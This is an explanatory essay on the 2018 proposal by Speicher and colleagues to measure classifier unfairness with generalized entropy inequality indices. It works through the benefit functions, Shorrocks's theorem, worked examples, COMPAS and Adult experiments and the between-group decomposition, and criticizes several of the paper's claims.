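# Measuring algorithmic unfairness with inequality indices: the 2018 proposal by Speicher and colleagues

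## The question: which of two unfair classifiers is more unfair?

A classifier is a rule, usually one that a computer learns from past records, that sorts people into classes, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan, or likely or unlikely to reoffend. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), Speicher, Heidari and colleagues asked how to tell which of two unfair classifiers is more unfair. They proposed giving each person a number, called the benefit, for how well that person fares under the prediction, then measuring how unequal the benefits are with the indices that economists use for incomes. They count the classifier with more unequal benefits as more unfair.

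Till Speicher, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Krishna Gummadi, Adish Singla and Muhammad Bilal Zafar worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Hoda Heidari at ETH Zurich, and Adrian Weller at the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. They presented the paper in London in August 2018 at KDD, a large conference on data mining.

### Fairness as a condition

The setting has two labels, and the positive one is always the one a person would rather have: the loan, or the low-risk rating that lets a defendant go home before trial. Each person also has a true label, which Speicher and colleagues take to be the label the person deserves. That makes four outcomes. A true positive gets the good label and deserves it; a true negative gets the bad label and deserves that. A false positive gets the good label without deserving it, and a false negative deserves it and goes without. (Anyone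 who has followed the debate about COMPAS, a tool that rates US defendants' risk of reoffending, should be careful here. Much of that debate counts "high risk" as the positive label, so its false positives are false negatives in this vocabulary.)

Group fairness requires some average to be the same for every group, say for men and women. Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates, meaning that the same share of each group gets the good label. Other conditions require equal error rates. The false positive rate is the share of undeserving people who get the good label, and the false negative rate is the share of deserving people who do not. Equality in both is called equalized odds, a term that Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) also use in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*. Calibration requires the share of undeserving people among those accepted, and the share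 of deserving people among those rejected, to be the same for every group.

Individual fairness compares people rather than averages. Speicher and colleagues report that the definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues requires someone to supply a measure of distance between people that suits the task. Two people's chances of getting the good label may then differ by no more than the distance between them. For example, if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances can be 0.50 and 0.58 but not 0.50 and 0.70.

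Speicher and colleagues raise two objections. The condition holds if every defendant is released before trial, even though some will abscond. It also still holds if all the labels of a classifier that meets it are flipped, so that release goes to exactly the people who will violate its terms. The condition therefore ignores what people deserve. These seem to be good objections to the definition, but they have little to do with its being a yes-or-no test. If one instead measured how badly the worst pair of people breaks the condition, releasing everyone would still count as perfectly fair.

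Speicher and colleagues instead require that people who deserve similar outcomes receive similar outcomes. This avoids the distance, which is often very hard to specify, and uses only the true labels. But the result then depends on those labels. If police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct, arrest records carry that bias into the "deserved" label, and no later step of the calculation removes it.

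### Why a yes or no is not enough

Speicher and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten people in three groups of two, four and four. Five of the ten deserve the good label. Two classifiers produce these rates:

| Rate | First classifier (groups 1, 2, 3) | Second classifier (groups 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.75 |
| False positive | 0, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.33, 1 |
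| False negative | 0, 1, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0.33 |
| Undeserving among the accepted | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.33 |
| Deserving among the rejected | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0.33, 1 |

The first classifier passes the test on acceptance rates but fails all the others, and the second fails every test. Here one can guess without any theory that the second is more unfair, because it makes three errors of each kind and the first makes two. The proposed measure gives the same ranking, with scores of 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

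In lecture slides of the same title, Speicher and colleagues compare a harder pair of classifiers on eleven people, split into groups of seven and four. Both classifiers make one false positive and one false negative in the larger group. In the smaller group, two people deserve the good label and two do not; one classifier rejects all four and the other accepts all four. Each classifier makes four errors in total, and neither has equal acceptance rates or equal error rates across the groups. We therefore cannot tell from the error count or these conditions which classifier is more unfair.

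Designers face this sort of choice because they cannot satisfy all the conditions at once, as several earlier studies had found. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 deserving people in the first and 20 in the second, and a classifier has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both. It accepts 40 deserving and 10 undeserving people in the first group, and 16 of each in the second. The error rates are equal, but the acceptance rates are 50% and 32%. Calibration also fails, because an accepted person is undeserving one time in five in the first group and one time in two in the second. Jin and colleagues note that calibration and equalized odds are compatible when the groups have the same share of deserving people, but designers can't count on that. Heidari wrote in the abstract of a later talk that designers often have to select the least unfair model from a set of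 unfair ones.

Another reason to measure unfairness is that methods for training fairer classifiers usually give up some accuracy, and we need to know how much fairness they gain to judge whether the trade was good. Researchers had been using proxies for fairness that were easy to optimize, but a proxy that suits one kind of model may not carry over to another. When it doesn't, the tradeoff curves of the two methods can't be compared. A score that depends only on predictions and true labels solves this problem. The difference between two groups' acceptance rates also solves it, so this argument supports measuring outcomes but doesn't by itself justify borrowing a measure from economics.

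The complaint about the plain difference is that it ignores group sizes without a stated justification. Suppose group A holds 70% of the undeserving people and group B holds 30%. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, and another has these rates reversed. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, but the first classifier wrongly accepts 74 of every 100 undeserving people and the second wrongly accepts 66. The between-group part of the new measure is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. According to the slides, a difference also compares only two numbers, so with three groups someone has to decide which differences to count.

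I think it's fair to say that group size should sometimes matter, though counting it has a cost.

The gap between two groups' rates gives the treatment of a 1% minority as much weight as the treatment of the other 99%, while a size-weighted score gives it less.

### What economists ask of an inequality index

An inequality index takes a list of incomes and returns one number. The best known is the Gini index, which is the average absolute difference between two randomly drawn incomes, divided by twice the mean income. Economists choose among the many indices by listing properties, or axioms, that a sensible index should have. Speicher and colleagues argue that the same properties suit a measure of unfairness. Some of the number pairs below come from *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025).

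| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only the amounts count, whoever holds them | (5, 10) and (10, 5) are equally unequal |
| Population invariance | Copying the whole population changes nothing | (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) are equally unequal |
| Transfer principle | Moving some income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their order, lowers inequality | (4, 6) is less unequal than (2, 8) |
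| Zero-normalization | Inequality is zero when everyone has the same | (7, 7, 7) scores 0 |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying every income by the same positive number changes nothing | (5, 10) and (50, 100) are equally unequal |
| Subgroup decomposability | The total is the inequality between group means plus a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group | For groups (1, 5) and (3, 7), the total is the inequality of (3, 3, 5, 5) plus weighted shares of the inequality of (1, 5) and of (3, 7) |

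Anonymity is a more questionable requirement for classifiers than it seems. If a classifier makes ten false negatives, the overall score is the same whether all ten fall on one ethnic group or are spread across everyone. Group membership enters the analysis only through decomposability. Speicher and colleagues point out that Dwork's definition violates anonymity because it depends on people's features, but the definition is meant to compare people by their features.

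The transfer principle has to be adapted for classifiers, because one person can't give another part of a prediction. The nearest equivalent is to correct one false positive and one false negative together, which takes benefit from a person who had too much and gives it to one who had too little.

Scale invariance is the axiom that economists argue about. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, observes that it is attractive for changes of currency but less so for comparing a poor society with a prosperous one. He describes an alternative axiom, that adding the same sum to every income should leave inequality unchanged, which the variance satisfies and the Gini index does not. For benefits, scale invariance means that a scale of 0, 1, 2 gives the same inequality as a scale of 0, 10, 20. The choice of zero still matters, because adding 1 to each benefit turns (0, 2) into (1, 3), which is less unequal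 on any index that satisfies the transfer principle, scale invariance and population invariance.

The Gini index has the first five properties but not the last. For the groups (1, 5) and (3, 7) from the table, the Gini index of all four incomes is 0.3125. The part between the group means is 0.125, and the part inside the groups, with the customary weights (each group's share of people times its share of income), is also 0.125. The remaining 0.0625 belongs to neither part. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) recounts that economists have known since the 1970s that this remainder appears when the groups' income ranges overlap. A 2026 proposal by Heikkuri and Schief does split the Gini index, but it starts from different axioms.

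### Shorrocks's theorem

Which indices do have all six properties? Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, answered this by starting from decomposability and deriving every index that has it. Jin and colleagues list his assumptions:

- The index is continuous and symmetric, which covers anonymity.
- It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all incomes are equal.
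- It has continuous second derivatives.
- It is additively decomposable for every division into groups, with weights that depend only on the groups' sizes and means.
- Copying the population leaves it unchanged.
- It satisfies the transfer principle.
- Multiplying all incomes by a positive number leaves it unchanged.

The theorem is that any such index is a generalized entropy index, up to a positive constant factor. These indices have one parameter, α. For α other than 0 or 1, the index is the average of (x/μ)^α − 1 over all incomes x, divided by α(α − 1), where μ is the mean income. At α = 0 and α = 1, the formula is logarithmic.

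Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, sketches the proof. Symmetry, zero at equality, decomposability and some smoothness imply that the index has the form (1/θ) Σ[φ(x) − φ(μ)], where φ is strictly convex and θ depends only on the mean and the number of people. Shorrocks derives this form by splitting the same incomes into groups in different ways and requiring the totals to agree. Decomposability therefore makes the index a sum of one-person terms, and the transfer principle follows from the convexity of φ. Scale invariance then yields a differential equation for φ whose solutions are a power of x, −log x or x log x, plus linear terms that cancel in the sum.

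In reporting the theorem, Speicher and colleagues state that generalized entropy is the only differentiable family of indices with population and scale invariance. That is wrong because it omits additive decomposability, the premise from which Shorrocks began. The Atkinson index is a counterexample. It gives the share of total income that a society could give up without losing welfare if it divided the rest equally. For positive incomes it is differentiable, population-invariant and scale-invariant, but it is not a generalized entropy index, and its within-group and between-group parts do not add up to the total.

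The slip matters because some counterexamples rank distributions differently from every generalized entropy index. One is the sum of the indices for α = 2 and α = 3, which is smooth and has both invariances. The Atkinson index is a less serious counterexample, since Cowell gives a formula that turns a generalized entropy index with α below 1 into an Atkinson index, and the two always rank distributions the same way.

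The Atkinson index does satisfy a weaker condition. In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, Shorrocks (1984) required only that total inequality be computable from each group's size, mean and inequality, by any rule. The indices that satisfy this condition are monotonic transformations of the additively decomposable ones. The Gini index fails even this condition, as Yaish and colleagues note.

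Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, pointed out that decomposable measures differ only in the weights they give to inequality within groups. Only the index with α = 0 is decomposable if the weights must be the groups' shares of the population, and only α = 1 if they must be shares of income. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, and that index is decomposable only because Shorrocks allowed other weights.

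With the missing premise restored, the case for generalized entropy is narrower than the paper's sentence suggests, because it depends on wanting a total that splits exactly into group parts. Without that requirement, the other axioms give no reason to prefer this family to the Atkinson or Gini index. Even a designer who wants the split must still choose α, which the theorem doesn't determine. Different values of α can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders.

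## From predictions to benefits to one score

An inequality index needs a list of non-negative numbers, and a classifier supplies only labels. Speicher and colleagues get from one to the other with a line of arithmetic. If 1 stands for the good label and 0 for the bad one, a person's benefit is

b = predicted label − true label + 1

Each person's benefit is their predicted label minus their true label, plus 1. A false negative therefore gets 0, a correct prediction gets 1, and a false positive gets 2. The difference between the labels shows whether the person received more or less than they deserved. Adding 1 keeps the benefit from going negative, since many inequality indices can't handle negative values.

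That rule is for individual fairness. The paper defines a separate benefit function for each group fairness condition. A dash means the condition leaves those people out.

| Condition | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal false negative rates | 1 | – | – | 0 |
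| Equal share of undeserving people among the accepted | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Equal share of deserving people among the rejected | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual fairness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A false positive has a benefit of 0, 1 or 2, depending on the row of the table. Speicher and colleagues explain that an outcome can be desirable for the person or for society. Releasing a high-risk defendant, for example, is desirable for the defendant but not for society.

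This choice can change which classifier looks worse. The earlier pair of classifiers, which swap false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.6 between two groups, have between-group scores of 0.06 and 0.04 if a correct rejection counts as the benefit. If an undeserved acceptance counts as the benefit instead, the scores are 0.008 and 0.010, so the second classifier looks worse.

### The index and its parameter

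Written for n benefits with mean μ, the generalized entropy index is

E = [1 / (n α (α − 1))] × Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1]

At α = 2, the value the paper uses, the index is the variance of the benefits divided by twice their squared mean. At α = 0 it is the average of ln(μ/b), called the mean log deviation, and at α = 1 it is the average of (b/μ) ln(b/μ), called the Theil index.

Li and Reiter (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality*, explain that small values of α emphasize differences at the bottom of the distribution and large values emphasize differences at the top. For a classifier, the people at the bottom are the false negatives and the people at the top are the false positives. Suppose one classifier wrongly rejects 10 people out of 100, another wrongly accepts 10, and both are right about everyone else:

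| α | 10 false negatives | 10 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.046 |

The order reverses between α = 2 and α = 3. Speicher and colleagues don't argue for 2 over nearby values, so anyone who uses their setting also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a view on how much worse it is to wrongly deny people a good outcome than to wrongly give them one.

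The mean log deviation cannot be used with this benefit rule, because a single false negative has a benefit of 0 and makes the score infinite. Economists have the same problem with zero incomes, and Li and Reiter mention that the World Bank replaces those zeros with ones. Doing that here would give every false negative a benefit of 1, the same as a correct prediction.

### Ten people, then eleven

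Here are the ten people from the paper's opening example, with the benefits that the rule gives them:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First classifier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
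| Benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives, so the mean benefit is 1 in both cases. The squared benefits average 1.4 for the first classifier and 1.6 for the second. Subtracting 1 and halving gives 0.2 and 0.3. (Readers who check the paper will find a diagram that lists the first classifier's benefits with the 0s and 2s swapped. The total comes out the same.)

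These scores are half the error rates of 40% and 60%. This happens whenever the two kinds of error are equally common, so the example doesn't show what the index adds to a count of errors.

The eleven-person example from the slides is more informative because both classifiers make four errors. The one that rejects the whole smaller group makes three false negatives and one false positive, and Speicher and colleagues give it a score of 0.25. The one that accepts that group makes three false positives and one false negative and scores 0.12. The variance of the benefits is 0.33 in both cases, because swapping the two kinds of error only reflects the benefits around 1. The mean benefits are 9/11 and 13/11, and the scores differ only because the index divides by the square of the mean.

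In general, if p is the share of false positives in the population and q the share of false negatives, the variance is p + q − (p − q)² and the mean is 1 + p − q, so the overall score depends only on these two shares. The mean enters the score because of scale invariance, and it creates a preference for false positives over false negatives. One might well want that preference in bail decisions, where a false negative means jailing someone who would have done no harm, but Speicher and colleagues argue for scale invariance on other grounds.

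### Why the fairest classifier may be the least accurate

Proposition 3.1 in the paper shows that some available classifier has zero unfairness exactly when some available classifier makes no errors. (The printed statement has "unfairness" in both conditions, but the proof uses errors in the second.) If there are no errors, everyone has a benefit of 1 and the index is zero. Conversely, zero unfairness means everyone has the same benefit. If that benefit is 1, there are no errors. If it is 2, every prediction is a false positive, so nobody deserves the good label and flipping all the predictions gives a perfect classifier. The proposition assumes that this flipped classifier is always available.

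Amazon Web Services' *Generalized entropy (GE)*, a documentation page for a model-auditing tool, states that the index is zero when all predictions are false positives and undefined when all are false negatives, because the mean benefit is then zero. A classifier that is wrong about everyone can therefore get a perfect score. This requires a population in which nobody deserves the good label, so the exact case will be rare, but cases close to it are not.

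Proposition 3.2 concerns people with identical features, whom no classifier can tell apart. Some of them, but fewer than half, deserve the good label, so the most accurate policy is to reject them all. According to the proposition, rejecting them all is not the fairest policy under any index that satisfies the transfer principle, population invariance and scale invariance.

If 10% of people are deserving, the proof works as follows. Rejecting everyone gives the deserving 10% a benefit of 0 and the other 90% a benefit of 1. Doubling every benefit moves the 90% to 2 and, by scale invariance, leaves inequality unchanged. Transferring one unit each from 9% of the population at 2 to an equal number at 0 then lowers inequality, by the transfer principle, and leaves 1% at 0, 18% at 1 and 81% at 2. A lottery that accepts each person with probability 0.9 produces this same distribution, so the lottery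 is fairer than rejecting everyone.

A shorter argument needs no lottery. Accepting everyone instead of rejecting everyone adds 1 to each person's benefit. If some people deserve the good label and others don't, this lowers any index with these properties, so accepting everyone always scores better than rejecting everyone.

Example A.1, in the paper's appendix, works out the size of the effect for α = 2. With 10% deserving:

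| Policy | Accuracy | Mean benefit | Variance | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| Accept everyone | 10% | 1.9 | 0.09 | 0.012 |

The variances are equal, so the whole difference again comes from the squared mean. Under the variance alone, which satisfies the rival axiom that Cowell describes, the two would tie. Accepting everyone is also fairer than any lottery here. Speicher and colleagues conclude that the fairest classifier can be arbitrarily less accurate than the best one. The accuracies differ by a factor of 9 in this case, and would differ by a factor of 99 if 1% were deserving.

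Additional false positives raise a classifier's unfairness score only up to a point. If there are no false negatives, the score peaks at 0.0625 when a third of the population are false positives, and each further false positive lowers it.

### The threshold experiment

Speicher and colleagues looked for the same conflict in real data. They used the Adult data set of 44,434 people to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the COMPAS data set of 5,786 defendants to predict who will commit no crime within two years. They trained three standard classifiers for accuracy: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest. Each one ranks people by how likely they are to have the good label. They then rejected a growing share of people from the bottom of the ranking and recorded accuracy and unfairness, averaging over ten random splits into 70% training and 30% test data.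 For comparison, they added an oracle with access to every true label.

The oracle's unfairness falls to zero when it has rejected exactly the undeserving people, about 75% of people in Adult and 45% in COMPAS, and then rises. For the three real classifiers, unfairness keeps rising as they reject more people, while accuracy first improves and then drops. So the fairest threshold for all three accepts everybody.

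We can calculate the end points from the shares of deserving people. Accepting everyone scores about 0.03 on Adult and 0.06 on COMPAS, and rejecting everyone scores about 0.17 and 0.61. (Amazon Web Services give the index a range of 0 to 0.5. That is a mistake, as the last figure shows, and with nine false negatives and one correct prediction the score is 4.5.)

On COMPAS, the classifiers are 65% to 67% accurate, with unfairness between 0.134 and 0.151. Releasing every defendant would be right 55% of the time and have less than half the unfairness of any of these classifiers.

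This is awkward for the paper, which criticizes Dwork's definition partly because it counts releasing everyone as fair. Under the new measure, that policy is less than perfectly fair but still fairer than three classifiers that try to tell people apart. The measure does much better on the paper's other complaint, about flipped labels. If half the people deserve the good label, flipping every prediction of a perfect classifier raises the score from 0 to 0.5.

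### How much rests on the benefit values

Speicher and colleagues leave two ways to avoid such results. One is to change the benefits, which they say depend on the context and the task. This can work. If every error is worth 0 and every correct label 1, accepting everyone in the population with 10% deserving scores 4.5 instead of 0.012, while rejecting everyone still scores 0.056. But a smaller change can make the problem worse. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) gave false positives a benefit of 1.5 instead of 2, which lowers the score for accepting everyone from 0.012 to 0.005.

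Giving false positives the highest benefit is debatable. Blandin and Kash (2023) point out that many fairness definitions treat a positive prediction as good for the person, though in many domains it isn't. A borrower who defaults on a loan may end up worse off than one the bank turned away.

The 1 added to avoid negative benefits also affects the score. Jin and colleagues write the rule more generally as a × (prediction − true label) + c. Because the index is scale-invariant, only the ratio c/a affects the score, and Speicher and colleagues set it to 1. A larger ratio shrinks every score, and Jin and colleagues warn that too large a ratio makes unfairness hard to see. Changing the ratio can also change which classifier ranks as more unfair. Suppose one classifier wrongly rejects 10 people out of 100 and another wrongly accepts 15. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, they score 0.056 and 0.048,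 so the first is more unfair. With benefits of 1, 2 and 3, they score 0.012 and 0.014, so the second is more unfair.

The other way out is to require a minimum accuracy and choose the fairest classifier that meets it. In the population with 10% deserving, any minimum above 10% rules out the absurd result of accepting everyone. But which classifier is fairest then depends largely on the minimum the designer sets. With a minimum below about 32%, the fairest option is to accept most people by lottery, and above that it switches abruptly to accepting nobody.

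The measure assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose the records wrongly mark 10 of 100 defendants as reoffenders. A classifier that copies the records scores 0, although it denies release to ten people who deserve it and would score 0.056 against correct labels. A classifier that gets everyone's conduct right scores 0.037 because its ten corrections look like false positives, so the measure rates it as less fair than the one that copies the errors.

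Accurate labels would not entirely remove the difficulty. The people in Proposition 3.2 look identical at the time of the decision, but some later reoffend and others don't. Treating them all alike still produces a positive score, so the measure counts some unpredictability as unfairness.

### Equality and how well off people are

An index that is zero whenever everyone has the same doesn't register how much they have. Heidari and colleagues, who include two of the authors of the original proposal, illustrate this with four models that predict salaries for five people. The last two columns apply the α = 2 index and one version of their alternative, the average square root of the benefits:

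| Model | Benefits | Inequality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

The index gives A and C the same score, though everyone is better off under C. It also ranks A above D, where four people gain and the fifth loses very little. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If only equality matters, a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off can count as an improvement.

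Heidari and colleagues propose judging a model from behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. The designer imagines being one of the people the model will judge, without knowing which. A cautious person would dislike the risk of a low benefit, so the measure averages b^α over everyone, where b is a person's benefit and α is between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of benefit to a person then adds less than the one before. The measure rises when everyone gains. Between two distributions with the same mean, it is higher for the more equal one and gives the same ranking as an Atkinson index. On COMPAS, five trained models had mean benefits between 0.89 and 0.97, and the measure and the Atkinson index ranked them identically.

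Welfare is easier to use in training. Heidari and colleagues minimize prediction error while keeping welfare above a set level, a convex problem that a computer can solve exactly and efficiently. Inequality fell as they raised that level. But welfare favours accepting everyone even more than the inequality index does. Heidari and colleagues show that when perfect prediction is possible, the perfect classifier has the lowest Atkinson index, but welfare is still highest when everyone gets the good label. Accuracy therefore has to be included separately, as it is in their training method.

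For yes-or-no decisions with benefits of 0, 1 and 2, I think the levelling-down objection is weaker than the salary example suggests. There are only two ways to make someone worse off. Wrongly rejecting a deserving person always raises the α = 2 score. Rejecting an undeserving person whom the classifier had accepted can lower the score, but this corrects an error.

The objection is stronger when accuracy itself is the benefit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of cancer screening, where lower accuracy for any group means more misdiagnoses in that group. Suppose a screening model is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another. Lowering accuracy for the first group to 70% raises overall unfairness but reduces the between-group component to zero.

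## Splitting unfairness into between-group and within-group parts

Overall unfairness and the between-group component can move in opposite directions because the between-group component is only one part of the total. If a group has n_g members, mean benefit μ_g and internal inequality E_g, the generalized entropy index of all n benefits is

E = Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α E_g + [1/(α(α − 1))] Σ (n_g/n)[(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

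The first sum is the within-group component. The second is the between-group component, which is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's mean benefit.

As Jin and colleagues note, the weights in the first sum add up to 1 only at α = 0 or α = 1. At α = 2, each group's weight includes the square of its mean benefit, but E_g is divided by that same square, so the two cancel. This leaves the ordinary split of a variance, in which the average variance inside the groups and the variance of the group means add up to the total variance. The index divides each of these parts by twice the squared overall mean.

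### Ten people in three groups

Here is the split at α = 2 for the ten people from the paper's opening example, whose groups have two, four and four members:

| Classifier | Mean benefit in groups 1, 2, 3 | Contribution of each group to the within-group component | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.1375, 0.0375 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

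The second classifier has no between-group unfairness, so it seems fairer than the first when only that component is considered, but its total unfairness is higher.

The between-group part is zero because every group has an average benefit of 1. In each group, the second classifier makes exactly one false positive, with a benefit of 2, and one false negative, with a benefit of 0. Yet it fails every group test in the opening table, and it is wrong about both members of group 1 and half the members of the other two groups.

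A group's mean benefit is 1 plus its share of false positives minus its share of false negatives, where both are shares of the whole group. Jin and colleagues use the term "equal benefit" when the difference between these two shares is the same in every group, which is exactly when the between-group component is zero. This difference also equals the group's acceptance rate minus its share of deserving people. The second classifier accepts 50%, 25% and 75% of the three groups, which are the shares that deserve the good label, so its between-group component is zero even though most of the people it accepts don't deserve that label. The first classifier accepts half of each group. Because the groups have different shares of deserving people, these equal acceptance rates make its between-group component positive.

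Equalized odds doesn't guarantee a between-group component of zero either. In the earlier example, two groups of 100 have 50 and 20 deserving people, and the false positive and false negative rates are 20% in both. The first group has 10 errors of each kind, which cancel out, but the second has 16 false positives and only 4 false negatives, so the mean benefits are 1 and 1.12. Jin and colleagues prove that equalized odds makes the component zero if the groups have the same share of deserving people.

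Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, omit the between-group component from their results because they take it to measure the same thing as their comparisons of true positive rates, the shares of deserving people who get the good label. But with benefits of 0, 1 and 2, the component can be zero even when these rates differ between groups. The second classifier accepts none of the deserving people in groups 1 and 2 and two thirds of those in group 3, yet its between-group component is zero.

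Speicher and colleagues describe their approach as unifying group and individual fairness, but each standard group condition needs its own benefit function. With the benefit function for acceptance rates, the between-group component is zero exactly when those rates are equal. But the total then measures how unequally the classifier distributes acceptances, regardless of who deserves them, and accepting everyone makes it zero. The benefit function for false negative rates leaves out undeserving people. So no single total measures individual unfairness and has a standard group condition as its between-group part. The between-group part of individual unfairness is zero when groups have equal average benefit, a condition few people had asked for before.

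### How group size enters

The two classifiers described earlier swap false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.6 between groups with 70% and 30% of the undeserving people. If a correct rejection counts as the benefit, the first classifier gives the groups mean benefits of 0.2 and 0.4, and the overall mean is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. The second reverses the group means, and its overall mean is 0.34.

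For two groups that make up shares w and 1 − w of the population, with a gap of d between their mean benefits, the between-group component at α = 2 is

w(1 − w)d² / (2μ²)

The numerator, which is the variance between the groups, is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.0084 for both classifiers. Dividing by 2 × 0.26² gives 0.06, and dividing by 2 × 0.34² gives 0.04. Speicher and colleagues offer this as a case where group sizes rightly matter, but they matter here only because treating the larger group badly lowers the mean benefit. That is also why the order reversed when we counted an undeserved acceptance as the benefit.

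Group size has a more direct effect when the groups themselves change. If the overall mean stays the same, a given gap between two groups adds about 1/25 as much to the between-group part when one group is 1% of the population as when the groups are equal in size.

### What the propositions establish

Proposition 3.3 supports the paper's claim that pursuing group fairness alone can increase overall unfairness. It compares two classifiers that meet the same minimum accuracy. The first minimizes overall unfairness, with any ties broken by the lowest between-group component. The second minimizes only the between-group component. If their between-group components differ, the second has higher within-group and overall unfairness.

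The proof is short. The group-only optimum must have the smaller between-group component. If its total were no higher, it would tie for the lowest total and win the tie-break, which contradicts the choice of the other classifier. So its total is higher, and since its between-group component is lower, its within-group component must be higher. (The printed constraint requires a minimum error instead of a minimum accuracy, evidently a slip, but the argument works under any constraint.)

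Suppose the two classifiers for the ten people are the only ones available and the minimum accuracy is 40% or less. Then the first classifier is the overall optimum and the second is the group-only optimum. Choosing the second instead of the first raises the within-group component from 0.175 to 0.3.

The proposition's baseline is the classifier with the lowest overall unfairness, which hardly anyone trains. Practitioners start from an ordinary classifier trained for accuracy and add a group constraint, a case the proposition doesn't cover. Adding the constraint can lower both components and the total. For example, if we correct one of the first classifier's false positives in group 2 and its false negative in group 3, every group has an average benefit of 1. The between-group component falls from 0.025 to 0, the within-group component from 0.175 to 0.1, and the total from 0.2 to 0.1.

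Proposition 3.4 concerns finer groups. If we split each racial group by gender, the between-group component can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. To see why, give everyone the mean of their finer group and split that list by race. The part between the races is the old between-group component, and whatever inequality remains inside each race adds to it. For example, take four groups of equal size:

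| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| White | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The mean benefit is 1 for each race and for each gender, so the between-group component is zero on either split. It is 0.02 when people are split by both race and gender into four groups. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. If we keep splitting until each person is their own group, the between-group component equals overall unfairness.

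The between-group share of the total can be anything from 0 to 1 (Proposition 3.5). It is 1 if everyone in one group gets a benefit of 1 and everyone else gets 0, and it is 0 if half of each group gets 1 and the other half gets 0. Speicher and colleagues conclude that methods aimed at group differences will reduce overall unfairness only when the between-group share is large. That conclusion is too strong, because fixing a group difference can also remove errors inside the groups, as it does in the corrected ten-person example.

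### The experiments on COMPAS and Adult

Speicher and colleagues also computed the between-group component in their threshold experiment for groups that combine gender and race, such as White women or Hispanic men. On the Adult dataset, the component is above zero when the classifier accepts everyone and falls almost to zero when the classifier rejects about 20% of people. It rises to a local peak at about 50% rejected, falls again, and then rises to its maximum when the classifier rejects everyone. On the COMPAS dataset, the pattern is the same but weaker.

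The between-group component is positive even when everyone gets the same label, because the groups contain different shares of deserving people. On the Adult dataset, the mean benefit is about 1.75 when everyone is accepted and 0.75 when everyone is rejected, so the same spread between groups makes the component more than five times as large when everyone is rejected.

For logistic regression on COMPAS, overall unfairness peaks near 0.6 and the between-group component peaks near 0.01. The overall peak is the score for rejecting every defendant, which isn't a realistic policy. At the classifier's ordinary threshold, overall unfairness is 0.145, so the between-group component could account for as much as 7% of it. Dividing one peak by the other gives less than 2%.

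Speicher and colleagues suspected that the between-group share is small because there are far fewer groups than people. To test this, they divided the COMPAS defendants by gender, race, age and every combination of the three, and found that the share grew with the number of groups. Subdividing groups can never shrink the share (Proposition 3.4), and even meaningless groups raise it a little. Sorting the roughly 1,736 people in a test set into 12 groups at random would give an expected share of 0.6%.

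The random forest had a much smaller between-group share than the other two classifiers on some splits, including gender. The three had similar accuracy and similar overall unfairness, so the decomposition showed a difference that the totals didn't.

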